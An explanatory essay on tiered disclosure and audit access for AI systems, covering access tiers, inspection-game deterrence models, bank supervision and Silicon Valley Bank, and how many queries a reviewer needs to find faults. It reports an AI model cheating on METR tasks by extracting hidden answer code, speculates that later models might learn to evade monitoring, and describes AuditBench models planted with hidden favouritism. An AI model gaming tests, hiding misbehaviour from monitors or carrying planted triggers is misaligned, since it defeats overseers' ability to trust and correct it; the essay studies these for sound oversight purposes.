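# Tiered Disclosure and Audit Access for AI Systems

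## What is tiered disclosure, and why can most people not examine an AI system?

Tiered disclosure means telling different groups different amounts about the same thing. In AI, it usually means that the company behind a system opens some of its records and internal workings to a few outside examiners, tells its customers less, and tells the public least. The idea is older than AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, prospective buyers and product-testing laboratories under strict terms, and that outsiders then rely on their conclusions.

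A software firm that builds a product on GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, sends text to OpenAI's servers and receives text back. Before answering, the model generates a chain of thought, which is text where it works through the problem. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for customers, describes this step in general terms, but the firm probably cannot read the chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to an earlier family of models that anyone can download, says that the models OpenAI hosts do not offer the raw chain of thought "for the time being".

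In June 2026 OpenAI gave more information and access to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR received the raw chain of thought, a "railfree" version of the model alongside the final one, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). OpenAI also told METR about incidents involving the model. On METR's software tasks, the model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The software firm might encounter similar behaviour in its own work, but it would have much less information to help recognise it.

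METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood informally that the staff were checking for confidential material, and it reports changing no conclusions at their request. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

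In this case, the software firm is a *principal*, meaning anyone for whom an AI system acts or who bears the risk of its actions. Users, customers, citizens and investors all count, as does a loan applicant whose application a bank runs through the model, even if the applicant has never heard of OpenAI. OpenAI is the *developer*, the company that builds the system and controls access to it. METR is a *reviewer*, an outside person or organization allowed to examine what most principals may not. An *inspection right* is a right, under a contract or a law, to examine a system, its records or its staff. A *disclosure tier* is a group of people who receive the same information about a system.

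### The usual tiers

The public is at the bottom tier and gets what the developer chooses to publish. For a new model, this is typically a system card, a long document about the model and the tests the developer ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, summarises pre-release tests and gives the company's own judgement of the risks. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 describes the training data by broad category, such as information publicly available on the internet. As Brundage and colleagues note, such material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, and a reader cannot tell from it whether the developer softened or left out a bad result.

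Customers can also ask the model their own questions, as many as they will pay for, and they get technical guides to using it. They see more of the model's behavior than the public does, but learn little more about how it works. Some of their questions may also go unanswered. OpenAI, for example, warns users of GPT-5.6 that safeguards may block or refuse some requests.

On paper, the next tier is vetted researchers, academics and others who would get extra access after someone has checked who they are and what they intend to do. This tier is the least settled. In *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) saw a role for government in arranging such access for "eligible" researchers, after commenters had named the lack of it as one of the main barriers to holding AI companies to account. *Towards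 Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes who audits AI systems and what access each group typically has. In its account, outside researchers have the same access as ordinary users, who can probe a system with inputs and observe its outputs.

Contracted reviewers, such as METR in the case above, see material that the developer withholds from the tiers below them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025, it read the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of the company's internal review, submitted written questions, and interviewed key employees. For a later Anthropic report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions both five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. Access also varies within this tier. Reuters'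 *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic is developing three levels of access for its outside evaluators.

Regulators are the top tier because a law can entitle them to examine a system whether or not the developer agrees. Vadlamani and colleagues describe them as checking documentation and logs, sometimes with full access to the model. But the tiers are ranked more by legal power than by depth of access, and a regulator may well see less than a contracted reviewer. Brundage and colleagues would send full audit reports to a company's board and executives, and only "in some cases" to regulators. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version, with sensitive information removed before publication.

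Access is also tiered inside the reviewing organisation. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Only the researchers working on a given model can see its outputs, and they refer to it by an animal codename. METR also counts it as a slip for staff to confirm that they do *not* have access to a model, since a listener could work out by elimination which models they do have access to.

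### Dividing access by role

This follows the principle of *least privilege*, which gives each person the minimum access their task requires. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to internal auditors, who check a company's controls from within and report to its board. Professional standards call for these auditors to have unrestricted access. Gomez and colleagues consider this too risky for a company whose files include the model itself, so they propose two groups. Generalist auditors would use the company's ordinary systems to read governance documents, policies, and personnel and finance records, and would judge whether its decision-making and procedures are sound. Technical evaluators would examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), records of attempts to break its safeguards,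 tests of its dangerous abilities, and evidence from security incidents. They would work in a "clean room", a closed computing environment with no outside network and no way to export data.

Gomez and colleagues also match the form of access to the kind of information:

| Information | Examples | Sensitivity | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Low to medium | Ordinary company systems |
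| Procedural | Internal procedures, system documentation | Medium | Ordinary access under a non-disclosure agreement, with limits on handling documents |
| Operational | Staff interviews, incident records | Medium to high | Controlled access, interview protocols, supervised reading of communications |
| Technical | Weights, logs, test results | High | Clean room, with monitored sessions and limits on time and number of queries |

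Gomez and colleagues propose this arrangement and do not claim that any developer works this way. It shows a difficulty with applying least privilege to auditing. The least sensitive documents describe what a company intends to do, while evidence of what its staff and models actually do is mostly in the bottom two rows. An auditor who reads only the least sensitive documents can confirm that a policy exists but can say little about whether anyone follows it.

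### Kinds of access

People in the field classify access to a model by how much of it a reviewer can see. With *black-box access*, a reviewer can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. With *white-box access*, a reviewer can examine the model's weights and internal computations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also counts fine-tuning as part of white-box access, which means training the model further and seeing how its behaviour changes. The paper places *grey-box access*, a partial view of the internals, between the two. For instance, a reviewer might see the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word as well as the word it produced.

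*Outside-the-box access* covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, documents, logs and staff. Most of what NTIA lists as information evaluators may need is of this kind, including how a company decides to build, release and change its systems.

A reviewer can have plenty of one kind of access and none of another. METR's list of its access to GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mention weights or internal computations. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box access sometimes includes the chain of thought. In their terms, METR had a generous form of black-box access and some outside-the-box information. Time is a separate limit. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators tend to get days rather than weeks, and that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. How much time and how much of each kind of access a reviewer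 needs to find a fault is a question for experiment.

### Why developers do not publish everything

The simplest remedy would be to let everyone examine every part of an AI system. Developers refuse for four main reasons, some better than others.

One reason developers limit access is to protect trade secrets. Competitors could copy a training method or a design, even without seeing it directly. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with grey-box access can work backwards from a model's word probabilities to parts of its architecture. But secrecy protects the developer, who also gains if faults stay hidden. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, from October 2026, cites a person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies, who said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reviewer needs to judge a model's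 risk, and that this can lead to arguments and redactions.

Theft of the weights is a more serious worry. Anyone with a copy can run the model outside the developer's control, and nobody can recall the copy. But some developers choose to publish their weights. Vadlamani and colleagues name Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as at least partly open, and think that people adopt such models more widely because they can evaluate them for themselves. So the case for secrecy depends on how dangerous a given model would be if misused and on how its developer makes money.

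People can misuse an AI system without having its weights. A precise description of how a safeguard works also shows people how to get around it. Charnock and colleagues mention details of the classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They also mention versions of a model that will help with anything, which a malicious evaluator could use in a cyberattack.

Personal data is the last of the four. Usage logs can contain what customers typed, and the privacy at stake is the customers', not the developer's. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees nearly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, but according to Reuters it still withheld customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture.

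These arguments against showing everything to everyone are much weaker against showing it to a few people under supervision. Charnock and colleagues think that leaks by evaluators are unlikely and that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably contain the risk. Some risk remains because attackers can target each new holder of a secret. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

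Even if a developer published everything, most principals would be unable to use it, because reading the evidence takes expert judgement. METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the model's cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted the cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400) when it excluded those attempts. METR considers none of these figures robust. A layperson with the same data could have picked any of the three in good faith.

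The work also takes time and money. According to METR's list of its publications, two specialists spent three weeks testing one part of OpenAI's defences, the system that monitors the company's own AI agents for misbehaviour. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026 to pay for work of this kind. Someone who downloads the weights of a large model also needs the computing power to run it and often, as NTIA observed, the surrounding software. Publication would help the few outsiders who have all of these resources. Everyone else would still have to trust what others report, though they would have more people to choose from.

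### The model and the company

A reviewer may examine an AI model, the company that runs it, or both. Tests of a model measure what it can do and how it behaves. When examining a company, a reviewer checks who may use an unreleased model, whether anyone watches the logs, and who can stop a release. METR does both. It publishes evaluations of individual models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and separately reviews Anthropic's reports on its own risks.

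Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole organisation, partly because a model can do harm inside a company even if the company never releases it. METR encountered the limits of model testing in June 2026. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported its model's misbehaviour, but a later model that seems to misbehave less might only have learned to evade the monitoring. METR thinks tests before release can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

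Looking only at the company has the opposite weakness. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the American credit bureau, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers used them. They also expect findings about a model to go out of date fastest, as people discover new ways around its safeguards. They expect findings about who decides what in a company to last longer and cost less to obtain.

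Whether tiered disclosure protects people who cannot examine a system themselves depends on three questions. Can a few reviewers *discipline* a system, meaning get its developer to build and run it more safely or honestly than it would without review, or get a faulty system corrected? When is *partial disclosure*, which withholds some relevant evidence from some or all principals, enough for those principals to rely on? What changes if the reviewer is a *fiduciary*, someone the law requires to act with loyalty and care for a beneficiary and to put the beneficiary's interests ahead of their own?

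## How can inspection by a few discipline a system that everyone else must trust?

A few reviewers can protect people who never see inside an AI system in two ways, *deterrence* and *correction*. Deterrence can work before anyone has found a fault, because the developer takes more care from the start if it expects that a reviewer may find one and that the finding would have consequences for it. Correction happens after a reviewer finds a fault in a model, when the developer retrains the model, restricts its use or withdraws it.

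Inspection can work through deterrence or correction, but deterrence can only influence choices. A developer that skips a safety test to release a model a month early knows that it is cutting a corner, and fear of exposure may stop it. That fear may also make the developer take care in places where the reviewer would never have looked. But many faults in AI models are not choices. OpenAI presumably did not intend GPT-5.6 Sol to extract hidden answers from METR's tasks, and fear of a penalty would at most have led its staff to look harder for such behaviour. For faults like this, most of the benefit of review has to come from correction, which helps only if a reviewer finds the fault and it is fixed before it causes harm.

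### When cutting a corner stops paying

A developer has reason to fear a reviewer only if several things happen in a row. The reviewer has to inspect, which happens with probability *p*. It has to detect the problem, with probability *d* if it inspects. The finding then has to reach someone who can act on it, such as a regulator, a large customer or the company's board, with probability *r*. If all of this happens, the developer loses an amount *L*, in fines, lost sales or a delayed release. Let *g* be what the developer gains by cutting the corner. For a developer that weighs only expected gains and losses, cutting the corner does not pay when

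p × d × r × L ≥ g

Suppose the gain is $10 million, the chance of inspection is 0.5, the chance of detection is 0.6, and the chance that a finding reaches someone who can act on it is 0.9. The three chances multiply to 0.27, so the loss must reach about $37 million to deter. Now suppose the developer can veto publication, and this lowers the last chance to 0.3. The product falls to 0.09, and the loss must reach about $111 million. The veto triples the loss needed to deter, even though the reviewer's skill and access are unchanged.

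Because the terms are multiplied together, a low value for any one of them lowers the product. Tripling the number of inspections could in principle make up for the veto, but *p* is already 0.5, so it cannot triple. Even if it could, changing a clause in the contract would probably be cheaper.

Adding a second reviewer raises the chance of detection from 0.6 to 0.84 if the two reviewers' misses are independent. Each misses the problem four times in ten, so both miss it 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the time. The loss needed to deter then falls to about 26.

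But reviewers who see the same material tend to miss the same things. Suppose that in three cases out of ten the evidence is only in records that the developer shows to neither of two reviewers, so both miss those cases. To detect 0.6 of all cases, each must detect six in seven of the rest, and together they detect 48 in 49 of the rest. Their combined chance of detection is 0.69, and adding more reviewers with the same access could not raise it above 0.7. A single reviewer who could also read the closed records, and was just as good with them, would reach 0.86.

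| Arrangement | p | d | r | Loss needed to deter a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, most findings get through | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 37 |
| One reviewer, developer has a veto | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 111 |
| Two reviewers, independent misses | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.9 | 26 |
| Two reviewers, same records closed to both | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.9 | 32 |
| One reviewer, no closed records | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.9 | 26 |

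With the same numbers, review can deter deliberate misconduct almost completely but leave most honest mistakes uncorrected. With one reviewer and a loss of 40, a calculating developer would never cut this corner on purpose. But if the developer does not know about the fault, there is only a 27% chance that the reviewer will detect it and alert someone who can act.

The condition leaves out the limit on penalties. A developer cannot lose more than it has, so no penalty will deter it if the gain is large enough, for instance because it believes that beating a rival to release will decide who dominates the market. The condition also leaves out faults that come to light without a reviewer because they hurt someone. Where the developer expects this, deterrence depends less on review.

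Reviewers also sometimes report careful developers by mistake. If this happens to one careful developer in ten, taking care lowers the chance of being reported from 0.6 to 0.1 rather than to zero, so *L* has to reach about 44 instead of 37 to deter carelessness. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on the theory of inspection, makes the related point that both sides have an interest in avoiding false alarms.

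Raising the penalty can also backfire. OpenAI told METR about incidents that METR might not have discovered on its own, and a developer that stands to lose heavily from every finding has a reason to stop volunteering such incidents. If the loss rises from 37 to 60, but the developer becomes so guarded that the chance of detection drops from 0.6 to 0.35, the expected loss is about 9.5. That is slightly less than the gain, so deterrence fails. The reviewer also finds fewer faults, so fewer are corrected. One way to reduce the problem is to penalize concealment heavily and self-reported faults lightly.

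### Why it helps to commit to a rate of inspection

So far *p* has been a fixed number. In practice, a reviewer decides whether to inspect, and the developer tries to guess the decision. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. According to *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), the field began with arms control in the 1960s and spread to areas such as auditing and environmental monitoring.

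Each side's best choice depends on what the other does. If the developer behaves well, inspecting it is a waste of effort. But if the reviewer doesn't inspect, the developer gains by cutting corners, which gives the reviewer a reason to inspect, which in turn gives the developer a reason to behave well. No pair of fixed choices is therefore stable. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, both act partly at random.

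In the earlier example with a loss of 40, the developer is indifferent between behaving and cheating when the chance of inspection is about 0.46. If an inspection costs the reviewer 1, cheating does 20 of harm to the people the reviewer is trying to protect, and inspecting a cheating developer prevents 10 of that harm on average, then the reviewer is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the developer cheats one time in ten. These two probabilities form the equilibrium, in which the reviewer and the people it protects together lose 2 on average, whether or not it inspects.

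Now suppose the reviewer announces that it will inspect with a probability of 0.46, or very slightly more, and the developer is sure that it will do so. The developer no longer gains by cheating, so it behaves, and the only remaining cost is that of inspecting, which averages 0.46. The reviewer inspects about as often as before, so the gain comes entirely from the change in the developer's behaviour.

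This happens even though the developer faces the same chance of inspection in both cases, because a reviewer that is free to change its mind would rather not inspect when it expects good behaviour. The developer knows this. Without commitment, the reviewer keeps inspecting only if there is enough cheating to make inspection worthwhile. A reviewer that has committed to inspecting doesn't need that incentive.

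Avenhaus and colleagues call it *leadership* when the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that in almost all games with finitely many choices, a player who can commit to a randomised strategy does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game in which both players move at once. The result assumes that the other player sees and believes the commitment, and it doesn't account for anything the reviewer learns later. A reviewer should be free to follow up a tip from the developer's staff, so it probably makes sense to commit to a minimum inspection rate and keep the right to inspect more often.

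Few reviewers of AI systems can commit to inspecting a fixed share of models. A reviewer that needs a fresh invitation for each model cannot promise to inspect half of them, and neither can one whose funding may run out. A contract or a law could fix the number of inspections and leave the dates to a lottery. The developer should know the rate but not the dates, so that it cannot prepare for a particular inspection. Whether the promise is believable also depends on who selects and pays the reviewer.

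A further problem appears when inspections are limited and the developer can count them. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studies an inspector with *m* inspections to use over *n* periods. Take the simplest case, where the developer wants to cheat once, gains 1 if it gets away with it, loses 1 if the inspector catches it, and is always caught if it cheats during an inspection. With both sides playing as well as they can and no commitment, the developer's expected gain is the number of ways to choose *m* periods out of *n* − 1, divided by the number of ways to choose at most *m* periods out of *n*. For a year with four quarters, this gives:

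| Inspections per year | Developer's expected gain from cheating | Chance of inspection in the first quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 3/11 = 0.27 | 4/11 |
| 3 | 1/15 = 0.07 | 7/15 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

An inspector with one inspection to use over four quarters uses it in the first quarter with probability 1/5. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second quarter, 1/3 in the third, and 1 in the fourth. Two inspections remove almost 75% of the gain from cheating, and a fourth inspection adds little.

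The best schedule does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so an inspector who doesn't know whether the developer cheated last quarter can follow the same schedule as one who does. Von Stengel also finds that if the inspector can commit to the schedule, and a detected violation harms both sides, the inspected party complies as long as any inspections remain. After the last one, it is free to violate. A developer should therefore never be able to tell that the year's last inspection is over, which is another reason to keep some chance of a further visit. The assumption that an inspection always catches a violation in progress is much too optimistic for AI. A reviewer that works permanently in a developer's offices brings *p* close to 1, but its chance of detecting a violation may still be low.

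### Can a few careful buyers protect the rest?

Reviewers with inspection rights might be unnecessary if ordinary competition kept sellers honest. The *informed-minority* argument holds that in a competitive market a small number of careful buyers is enough to do this. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) describes the argument as a cornerstone of the economic approach to standard-form contracts, the take-it-or-leave-it terms that come with most products, and notes that people often invoke it against regulating such contracts.

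A software company that earns 20 from each of its 1,000 customers could add a harsh clause to its licence and save 2 per customer. Customers who read the licence would notice and go elsewhere. The company cannot tell in advance who reads, so it has to offer everyone the same licence. If 91 or more customers read it, the company would lose more from their departure than it would save on everyone else, so it leaves the clause out, and the up to 909 customers who don't read the licence also get fair terms.

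Whether this works depends on how many people read. Bakos and colleagues tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and recorded who opened the licence agreement. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers did, and most of those read no more than a small part. With two readers, the company in the example would lose 40 and save 1,996. PC Pitstop offered $1,000 in its licence to anyone who read the relevant passage, and according to *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, it took four months for someone to claim the prize.

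The licences were only a click or two away, so Bakos and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is probably the effort of reading and understanding the terms, not the effort of finding them. An AI model is much harder to understand than a software licence, so publishing more about it is unlikely to produce many informed customers. But the study counts only people who opened a licence, so it would miss any shoppers who learned about bad terms from a product review or a newspaper.

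Large corporate customers may be the best candidates for an informed minority in AI. A bank that plans to use a model for lending decisions will probably test it first. But the bank's testing helps other customers only if the developer cannot treat careful customers differently from careless ones. A developer can recognise a customer like the bank and satisfy it with a separate contract, leaving everyone else with what they had before. Reviewers are even easier to recognise, so it is important to know whether the system they inspect is the one that other people get.

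### How a reviewer differs from a careful buyer

A careful buyer puts pressure on a company by leaving. A reviewer usually spends little or nothing on the product, so its departure would hardly matter, but it can warn other people. In the software company example, 91 customers had to read and understand the licence. If a reviewer publishes a short warning, 91 customers still have to hear it and leave, but only the reviewer has to read and understand the licence. One capable reviewer can therefore replace many careful buyers. It can also reach regulators, investors and journalists, who may cost the company more than the customers would.

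This power depends almost entirely on publication. Unless the developer wants to act on a reviewer's findings, a reviewer that may not publish them or report them to a regulator has less influence over the developer than one dissatisfied customer with a large account, who can stop buying without anyone's permission. The people who hear the warning must also be able to respond. A loan applicant, for example, cannot choose which model the bank uses and may not know that it uses one.

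Buyers and reviewers also have different incentives to get things right. A careful buyer who misjudges a product bears part of the loss. A reviewer that misses a fault may lose some reputation, but the harm usually falls on others.

The informed-minority argument assumes that the few who check want the same things as everyone else. In the example, the clause that drives readers away is also bad for people who don't read the terms. If the readers were all businesses and cared only about the limits on the seller's liability, the company could change those limits to satisfy them and keep a clause that lets it sell private users' personal data.

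AI reviewers may well be in the position of those businesses. METR looks mainly for dangerous abilities and for signs that a model might sabotage its developer. The loan applicant wants to know whether the model treats people like them unfairly. The deterrence condition applies to each harm separately, so a reviewer with a high chance of detecting sabotage may have almost no chance of detecting unfair lending decisions if it never looks for them. Review could even make the applicant worse off if the developer has limited safety staff and moves them from work on unfairness to the problems its reviewers test for.

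The interests of reviewers and customers sometimes conflict directly. A reviewer worried about cyberattacks may press for stricter safeguards, which may then block legitimate requests from a software firm that pays for the model. But sometimes a reviewer is useful because its interests differ from those of customers. Even well-informed customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, so a reviewer that cares about people who never bought the model can protect them from harm when careful buyers would not.

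### What closer supervision changed at banks

Bank supervision is probably the closest thing to a long-running trial of inspection by a few. Government examiners read the internal records of American banks, question their managers and tell them to fix what is wrong, none of which depositors can do. The interests also differ in the way just described. When a bank fails, part of the cost falls on borrowers and other banks, so its managers may take more risk than is good for everyone else.

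The effect of bank examiners is hard to measure because they spend most of their time on banks that are large or already in trouble, so a simple comparison might make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) gets around this problem by using differences between the districts of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The Fed supervises bank holding companies through twelve districts, whose borders date from 1913, and each district pays most attention to its own largest banks. In 2014 the largest bank in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank with $20 billion would have ranked near the top in St Louis but nowhere near it in New York.

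Hirtle and colleagues first used confidential records of examiners' hours from 2006 to 2014 to check that rank brings attention. They found that the top banks in a district (the five largest and any others close in size to the fifth) received at least twice as many hours as their size, complexity, performance and risk rating would predict. They then paired each top bank with two similar banks from other districts that were not at the top there, and compared results from 1991 to 2014.

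The closely supervised banks made safer loans. The share of their loans in trouble was about a quarter lower than at the matched banks, although the evidence for this in the simple comparison was fairly weak (significant at the 10% level). Their return on assets also varied only 60% as much, and the evidence for this was stronger. The differences were larger in downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that a 20% increase in supervisory hours is associated with 9–10% lower earnings volatility.

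The extra attention did not seem to hurt the banks, which were about as profitable as the others and grew about as fast. This is some evidence against the common worry that outside review slows companies down, though earlier research cited by Hirtle and colleagues often linked stricter examiners to slower loan growth.

The biggest bank in a region might be safer for reasons unrelated to examiners, for example because its customers have fewer alternatives. Hirtle and colleagues matched banks on their share of local deposits, and got similar results when they also matched on past performance and market value, but they say they cannot rule out such explanations. They cite separate studies in which banks became riskier and less profitable after nearby supervisory offices closed, which also suggests that supervision reduces risk. The comparison leaves out the very largest banks because they had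 no suitable match, and failures were too rare to study, so the evidence covers ordinary riskiness and doesn't show whether supervision prevents disasters.

The study also cannot show whether banks behaved better because they expected scrutiny or because examiners found problems and made the banks fix them. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that outside attention may also give a bank's own risk managers more weight in internal arguments. Similarly, safety staff at an AI company who have failed to get a problem fixed may have more success when they can point out that a reviewer will ask about it next month.

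Bank examiners keep their ratings, most of their findings and most of their instructions to banks confidential. They are an exception to the earlier claim that a reviewer's influence depends on publication, because they report to a regulator that can act on what they find. If a bank ignores a confidential warning, the Federal Reserve can fine it, restrict its growth or stop it from paying dividends. A private reviewer with no such powers cannot expect the same results from confidential findings.

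### Silicon Valley Bank

Even examiners with these powers may fail to use them in time. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, collapsed in March 2023. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March, and management expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. The state regulator closed the bank. The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision and published documents that it would normally keep confidential.

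The bank's assets had grown from $71 billion to over $211 billion in two years. It held long-term securities that lose value when interest rates rise, and relied on uninsured deposits that customers could withdraw at once. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, examiners noticed deficiencies in the bank's interest-rate risk management in three successive annual examinations. They did not issue a formal finding until about four months before the bank failed. The table combines the review's list of open issues with a summary of later events from JD Supra, a legal news site.

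| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations | Examiners identify deficiencies in interest-rate risk management but issue no formal finding |
| November 2021 | Examiners issue six findings on the bank's ability to meet withdrawals; all six are still open when it fails |
| May 2022 | Examiners issue findings on the board, internal audit and risk management |
| August 2022 | Supervisors tell the bank that they intend to take non-public enforcement action |
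| November 2022 | Examiners issue a formal finding on interest-rate risk |
| March 2023 | The bank fails while supervisors are still finalising the enforcement action and a lower rating |

The Federal Reserve issued 54 findings to the bank from 2019 on. When the bank failed, 31 were still open, three times the average at comparable banks.

The deterrence condition was not met, even though the chance of inspection was close to 1 and the examiners detected several of the faults that mattered. Findings without consequences do not deter, however many there are, and these gave the bank no reason to care. It kept a satisfactory rating for its management from 2017 through 2021, although examiners had repeatedly noted weaknesses in its risk management. Correction failed too, since the warnings about withdrawals came sixteen months before the run and the bank had still not dealt with them.

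The bank had also breached its internal limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* describes how, in April 2022, the bank changed its model's assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank. This removed the breach without reducing the risk. A developer would be doing much the same thing if it trained a model to pass one particular safety test without changing how the model behaves elsewhere.

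The supervisors were slow partly because, as staff told the reviewers, they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required this. They gathered more evidence before acting, and sometimes did not act at all. In 2021 they told the bank to expect an agreement on its information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it. When the bank passed $100 billion in assets, a new team took over and needed time to assess it, and its earlier good ratings made bad ones harder to justify. The Federal Reserve also had fewer supervisory staff for a larger industry. Their number fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking sector's assets grew by 37%.

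The Federal Reserve's Board in Washington, which grades the regional staff who supervise banks, did not catch the problem. It gave the relevant programmes in San Francisco one of its two best grades every year from 2019 to 2022. This second layer of review did little good, perhaps because the Board judged the quality of the plans and not whether banks had fixed anything.

The review has obvious limits. Federal Reserve staff wrote it in under seven weeks, and the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that they had the benefit of hindsight. The review also puts part of the blame on the loosening of bank rules after 2018. The American Action Forum, a think tank, disputes this and points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate increases, but it accepts that supervision was weak. ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog report finds flaws in Fed’s supervision of SVB* (2023) reports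 that the Federal Reserve's inspector general also faulted the supervisors for failing to adapt as the bank grew and failing to scrutinise what rising rates would do to its investments. So the criticism of the supervisors does not depend on who is right about the rules.

One failure does not disprove the average effect Hirtle and colleagues found. Closer supervision may well make most banks somewhat safer and still fail at a bank that grows very fast, but leading AI developers normally grow fast. A review process that needs three annual examinations to reach a formal finding would be useless for a model that its developer replaces after six months.

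Anthropic has compared METR's employee-level access to the work of bank examiners. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag in October 2026 that the comparison works against Anthropic, since large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and METR has six people. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell sells security services and has no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but his point about numbers is reasonable, and the number of inspectors affects the chance of detection.

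The failure of Silicon Valley Bank suggests that inspectors' powers and deadlines matter at least as much as the number of inspectors. The bank's examiners could have forced changes but did not, and METR, as a private organisation, has no legal power to force any. But an AI developer can correct some faults much faster than a bank can. A bank that sells billions of dollars in long-term securities after interest rates have risen must take a large loss. A developer that hosts its own model can restrict it within hours, so if correction takes months, probably nobody has decided to do it.

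## How much access does a reviewer need to find a fault?

The number and powers of inspectors matter only if they can find the fault. In the deterrence condition, *d* was the chance that a reviewer detects a problem when it inspects, and the examples assumed a value of 0.6. The actual value depends on the fault and on what the reviewer may examine. An ordinary customer with a modest budget could find some faults almost every time, while a reviewer with access to the model's weights might still miss others.

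### What queries alone can show

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in a fraction *q* of its conversations, and a reviewer with black-box access holds *n* test conversations with it. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − q. If the tests are independent, they all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If a fault appears in one in 10,000 conversations on average, a reviewer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 tests.

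| How often the fault appears | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 3,000,000 |

By the same formula, a reviewer who runs 30,000 tests and finds nothing can be fairly confident that the fault appears less than once in 10,000 conversations. But a model that holds 10 million conversations a day could still give dangerous advice in several hundred of them.

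Someone also has to recognise the dangerous advice. A person reading one conversation a minute would need 500 hours to read 30,000, so a reviewer will probably have another AI model read them first. If that model catches 80% of the dangerous advice, the reviewer needs about 37,500 tests instead of 30,000. If it also raises a false alarm once in 1,000 conversations, a person will have about 37 false alarms and three real finds to sort through, which should take about an hour. For faults of this kind, queries work well and take little effort.

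Running many tests is easier than making them independent and similar to real use. A reviewer may reach 10,000 tests by writing 100 scenarios and rewording each one 100 times. If the fault depends on the scenario rather than the wording, and one scenario in 10,000 triggers it, these tests have about a 1% chance of finding it, compared with 63% for 10,000 independent scenarios.

The formula fails completely when a fault appears only in conditions that the reviewer does not think to test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of models with deliberately planted faults. One gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. If one user in 10,000 is such a researcher, the fault is as common in real use as the dangerous advice above. But a reviewer who never claims to work at Anthropic will not find it in 30,000 tests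 or even 30 million, while one who suspects favouritism could find it in a handful. Much of the value of deeper access comes from hints about where to look, such as a reason to suspect favouritism.

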